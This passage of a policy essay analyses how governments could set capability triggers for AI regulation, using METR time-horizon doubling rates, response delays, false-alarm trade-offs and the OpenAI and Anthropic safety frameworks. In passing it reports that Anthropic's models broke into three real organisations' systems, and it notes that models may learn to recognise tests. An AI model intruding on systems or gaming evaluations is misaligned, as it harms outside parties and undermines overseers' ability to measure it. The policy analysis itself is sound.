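If the government underestimates the growth rate, it can lose most of its warning time. A 23-hour trigger is 2.9 doublings below the danger level, so the warning time depends on how long each doubling takes. If the government expects seven months per doubling and the true figure is four, it will get 11 months' warning instead of 20. At 89 days per doubling, it will get eight. Acceleration after the trigger also shortens the warning. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a trigger that would give 20 months' warning at a steady four months per doubling gives about 16.

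The forecast becomes easier because the government asks how fast one measure will grow over the next 20 months, rather than when AI will transform the world. Forecasters have some track record on narrow, short-term questions, and they find out within two years whether they were right.

The danger level is harder to improve this way, because choosing it requires a theory of what an AI with a given horizon could do. If the true danger level is 17 hours instead of 167, AI will reach it about 13 months earlier at four months per doubling, and the best models may already have done so. If it is 1,670 hours, the government has about 13 months more than it thought. A tenfold error in the danger level therefore matters about as much as mistaking a four-month doubling time for a seven-month one.

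A government could make the forecast explicit, as the Environment Agency does. At each review it would estimate how many months remain before the danger level, and start its response once that number falls to the time the response takes. The trigger would then change with the growth rate. But a minister who doesn't want to act could argue that growth is slower than estimated, while a fixed trigger would be harder to dispute.

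### What takes twenty months?

The response time runs from when the indicator crosses the trigger until the countermeasure works. Twenty months is quick for a new law. That could include two months to measure the model and publish the result, six to pass the law, and 12 to put it into effect.

Two months is a realistic allowance for measurement, since METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart on 8 May. Six months to pass a law would be fast for most legislatures, and twelve months to put it into effect may be too short. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires audits of AI companies, but the audits don't start until 2028. An auditor then needs time to find a problem, and the company needs time to fix it.

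A legislature can also delay its response after it has begun. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, at least 40 months after the Act came into force.

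The two months for measurement start when METR evaluates a model, which the company may already have been using for some time. If the company's best internal system is another four months ahead of what METR can test, the government needs to plan for 24 months. At four months per doubling, this halves the trigger, from about 5 hours to 2.6. A company could avoid this extra delay by sharing its internal results with the government, without revealing the results to competitors.

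Infrequent checks add a further delay. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual checks. A model that passes the trigger just after a check goes unnoticed for a year. London checks its indicators every five years for a project that takes 30 years. For a response that takes 20 months, the same proportion would mean checking about every three months.

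### False alarms and missed warnings

An early trigger gives more warning but is also more likely to be a false alarm. In 2021, for example, the Environment Agency found that river flows into the Thames Estuary were increasing, but it couldn't say whether the increase was lasting or due to chance.

AI measurements are noisy too. Suppose later readings are as uncertain as METR's 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. A government that waits until the whole interval is above its trigger will act about five months after the central estimate crosses it. A government that acts when the top of the interval crosses the trigger will act about ten months before the central estimate does. The two rules lead to action about 15 months apart, which is three-quarters of the 20 months the response needs.

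How much evidence a government should require before acting depends on what the response costs. Imagine that a serious AI attack would do £50 billion of damage. Hiring a team of inspectors would cost £25 million and prevent a tenth of the damage, so it pays on average if the chance of an attack is above 0.5%. Stopping the largest training runs for six months would cost £5 billion and prevent all of the damage, so it pays on average only if the chance is above 10%. The two responses therefore need different triggers, and the government should hire the inspectors on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before it stops the training runs.

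The government could also require several indicators to agree before it acts. Suppose each of three indicators gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger, and detects real danger 80% of the time. If the government acts when at least two go off, false alarms fall to about 3% and detection rises to about 90%. This works only if the indicators' errors are independent, which wasn't true of the components of the Leading Economic Index in 2022. Several AI indicators could also fail together if they all rely on tests that models have learned to recognise.

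### Would anyone honour the trigger?

A well-placed trigger is useful only if someone acts when an AI system reaches it. Sarma and colleagues recommend "explicit triggers for reassessment". For example, they say a government should revise plans that assume long timelines when AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

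Both examples have problems. If the danger level is one working month, a trigger set at a two-week project, or about 80 working hours, is only one doubling below it, which gives about four months' warning at the recent pace. The other trigger is ambiguous. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research, but it led or collaborated on more than 90%. Depending on which figure they used, one official could say the company was only halfway to the trigger and another could say it had passed the trigger long ago.

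The same report warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already reached milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional exams, but none of them changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, that people will argue about what it means when AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

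These two pieces of advice are compatible, since a government can commit to reviewing its policy without committing to a particular result. But a review takes time, and officials can repeat it until it is too late to act. A compromise would be to name the person who must decide, give her a deadline, and prepare a modest measure that takes effect if she does nothing by then. She could still overrule the measure, but she would have to explain why.

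OpenAI set a trigger before its models reached it. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" ability in an area such as cybersecurity. If a model reaches "Critical", safeguards are also required during development. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and said that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

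The trigger changed OpenAI's behavior within weeks. But OpenAI wrote the rule and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough, and the rule let it release a restricted version almost immediately.

Anthropic had made a more demanding commitment, promising to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, because it allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

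These two cases suggest that companies are more likely to keep a trigger that restricts a product than one that makes them stop while competitors continue. That is very little evidence, and companies don't always act as their pledges suggest. Although Anthropic no longer had a general promise to pause, it reported in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

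A government can make a trigger harder to abandon by writing it into law and setting aside the money in advance. Even London's flood plan lacks some of this protection. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* describes a letter in which the plan's advisers asked the environment secretary to give the plan legal force in planning decisions and to find long-term funding for it. The advisers didn't think good indicators were enough, even though hardly anyone disputes that the sea is rising.

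### Acting before the trigger

A 20-month response would probably come too late, so a government could try to shorten it. It could pass the law now, hire the inspectors, agree with companies on how they will share results, and leave the strictest powers unused until the indicator reaches the trigger. The next table shows how much this would raise the trigger, still assuming a danger level of 167 hours.

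| Response time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 23 hours | 5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 12 months | 51 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours |
| 6 months | 92 hours | 59 hours | 40 hours |

If the government can respond in six months, it can wait for much stronger evidence and doesn't need as accurate a forecast. The highest trigger in the top row is about 16 times the lowest, but in the bottom row it is only 2.3 times the lowest. Preparation therefore partly substitutes for a better forecast. It also reduces the effort wasted on a false alarm, because the government has less left to do after the alarm and can stop sooner.

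All the triggers in the bottom row are above 16 hours, so a government would also have to pay for harder tests before it needed them.

Reeder and Ranger give a similar example from flood defence. A town can build a sea wall on larger foundations than it needs now, so that it can raise the wall later instead of replacing it. The larger foundations cost more, and the town may never need the extra size. For AI, Sarma and colleagues recommend early spending on technical experts, the capacity to test models, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. They expect these to be worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

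They make a similar point about jobs. A government can wait until AI puts people out of work before it pays for retraining or more generous unemployment benefits, because it can see the losses as they happen. But it may need years to pass the laws and build the programmes that deliver the help. If it waits for the losses before starting this work, many workers will go without help when they most need it.

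The case for acting early is much weaker for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a long halt to training. If a government halts training years before the danger arrives, it gives up the benefits of better AI during that time, and the public may be less willing to accept a second halt. Preparations also go out of date. Inspectors who could test the models of 2026 may not know how to test those of 2028, so the government has to keep retraining its inspectors while it waits.
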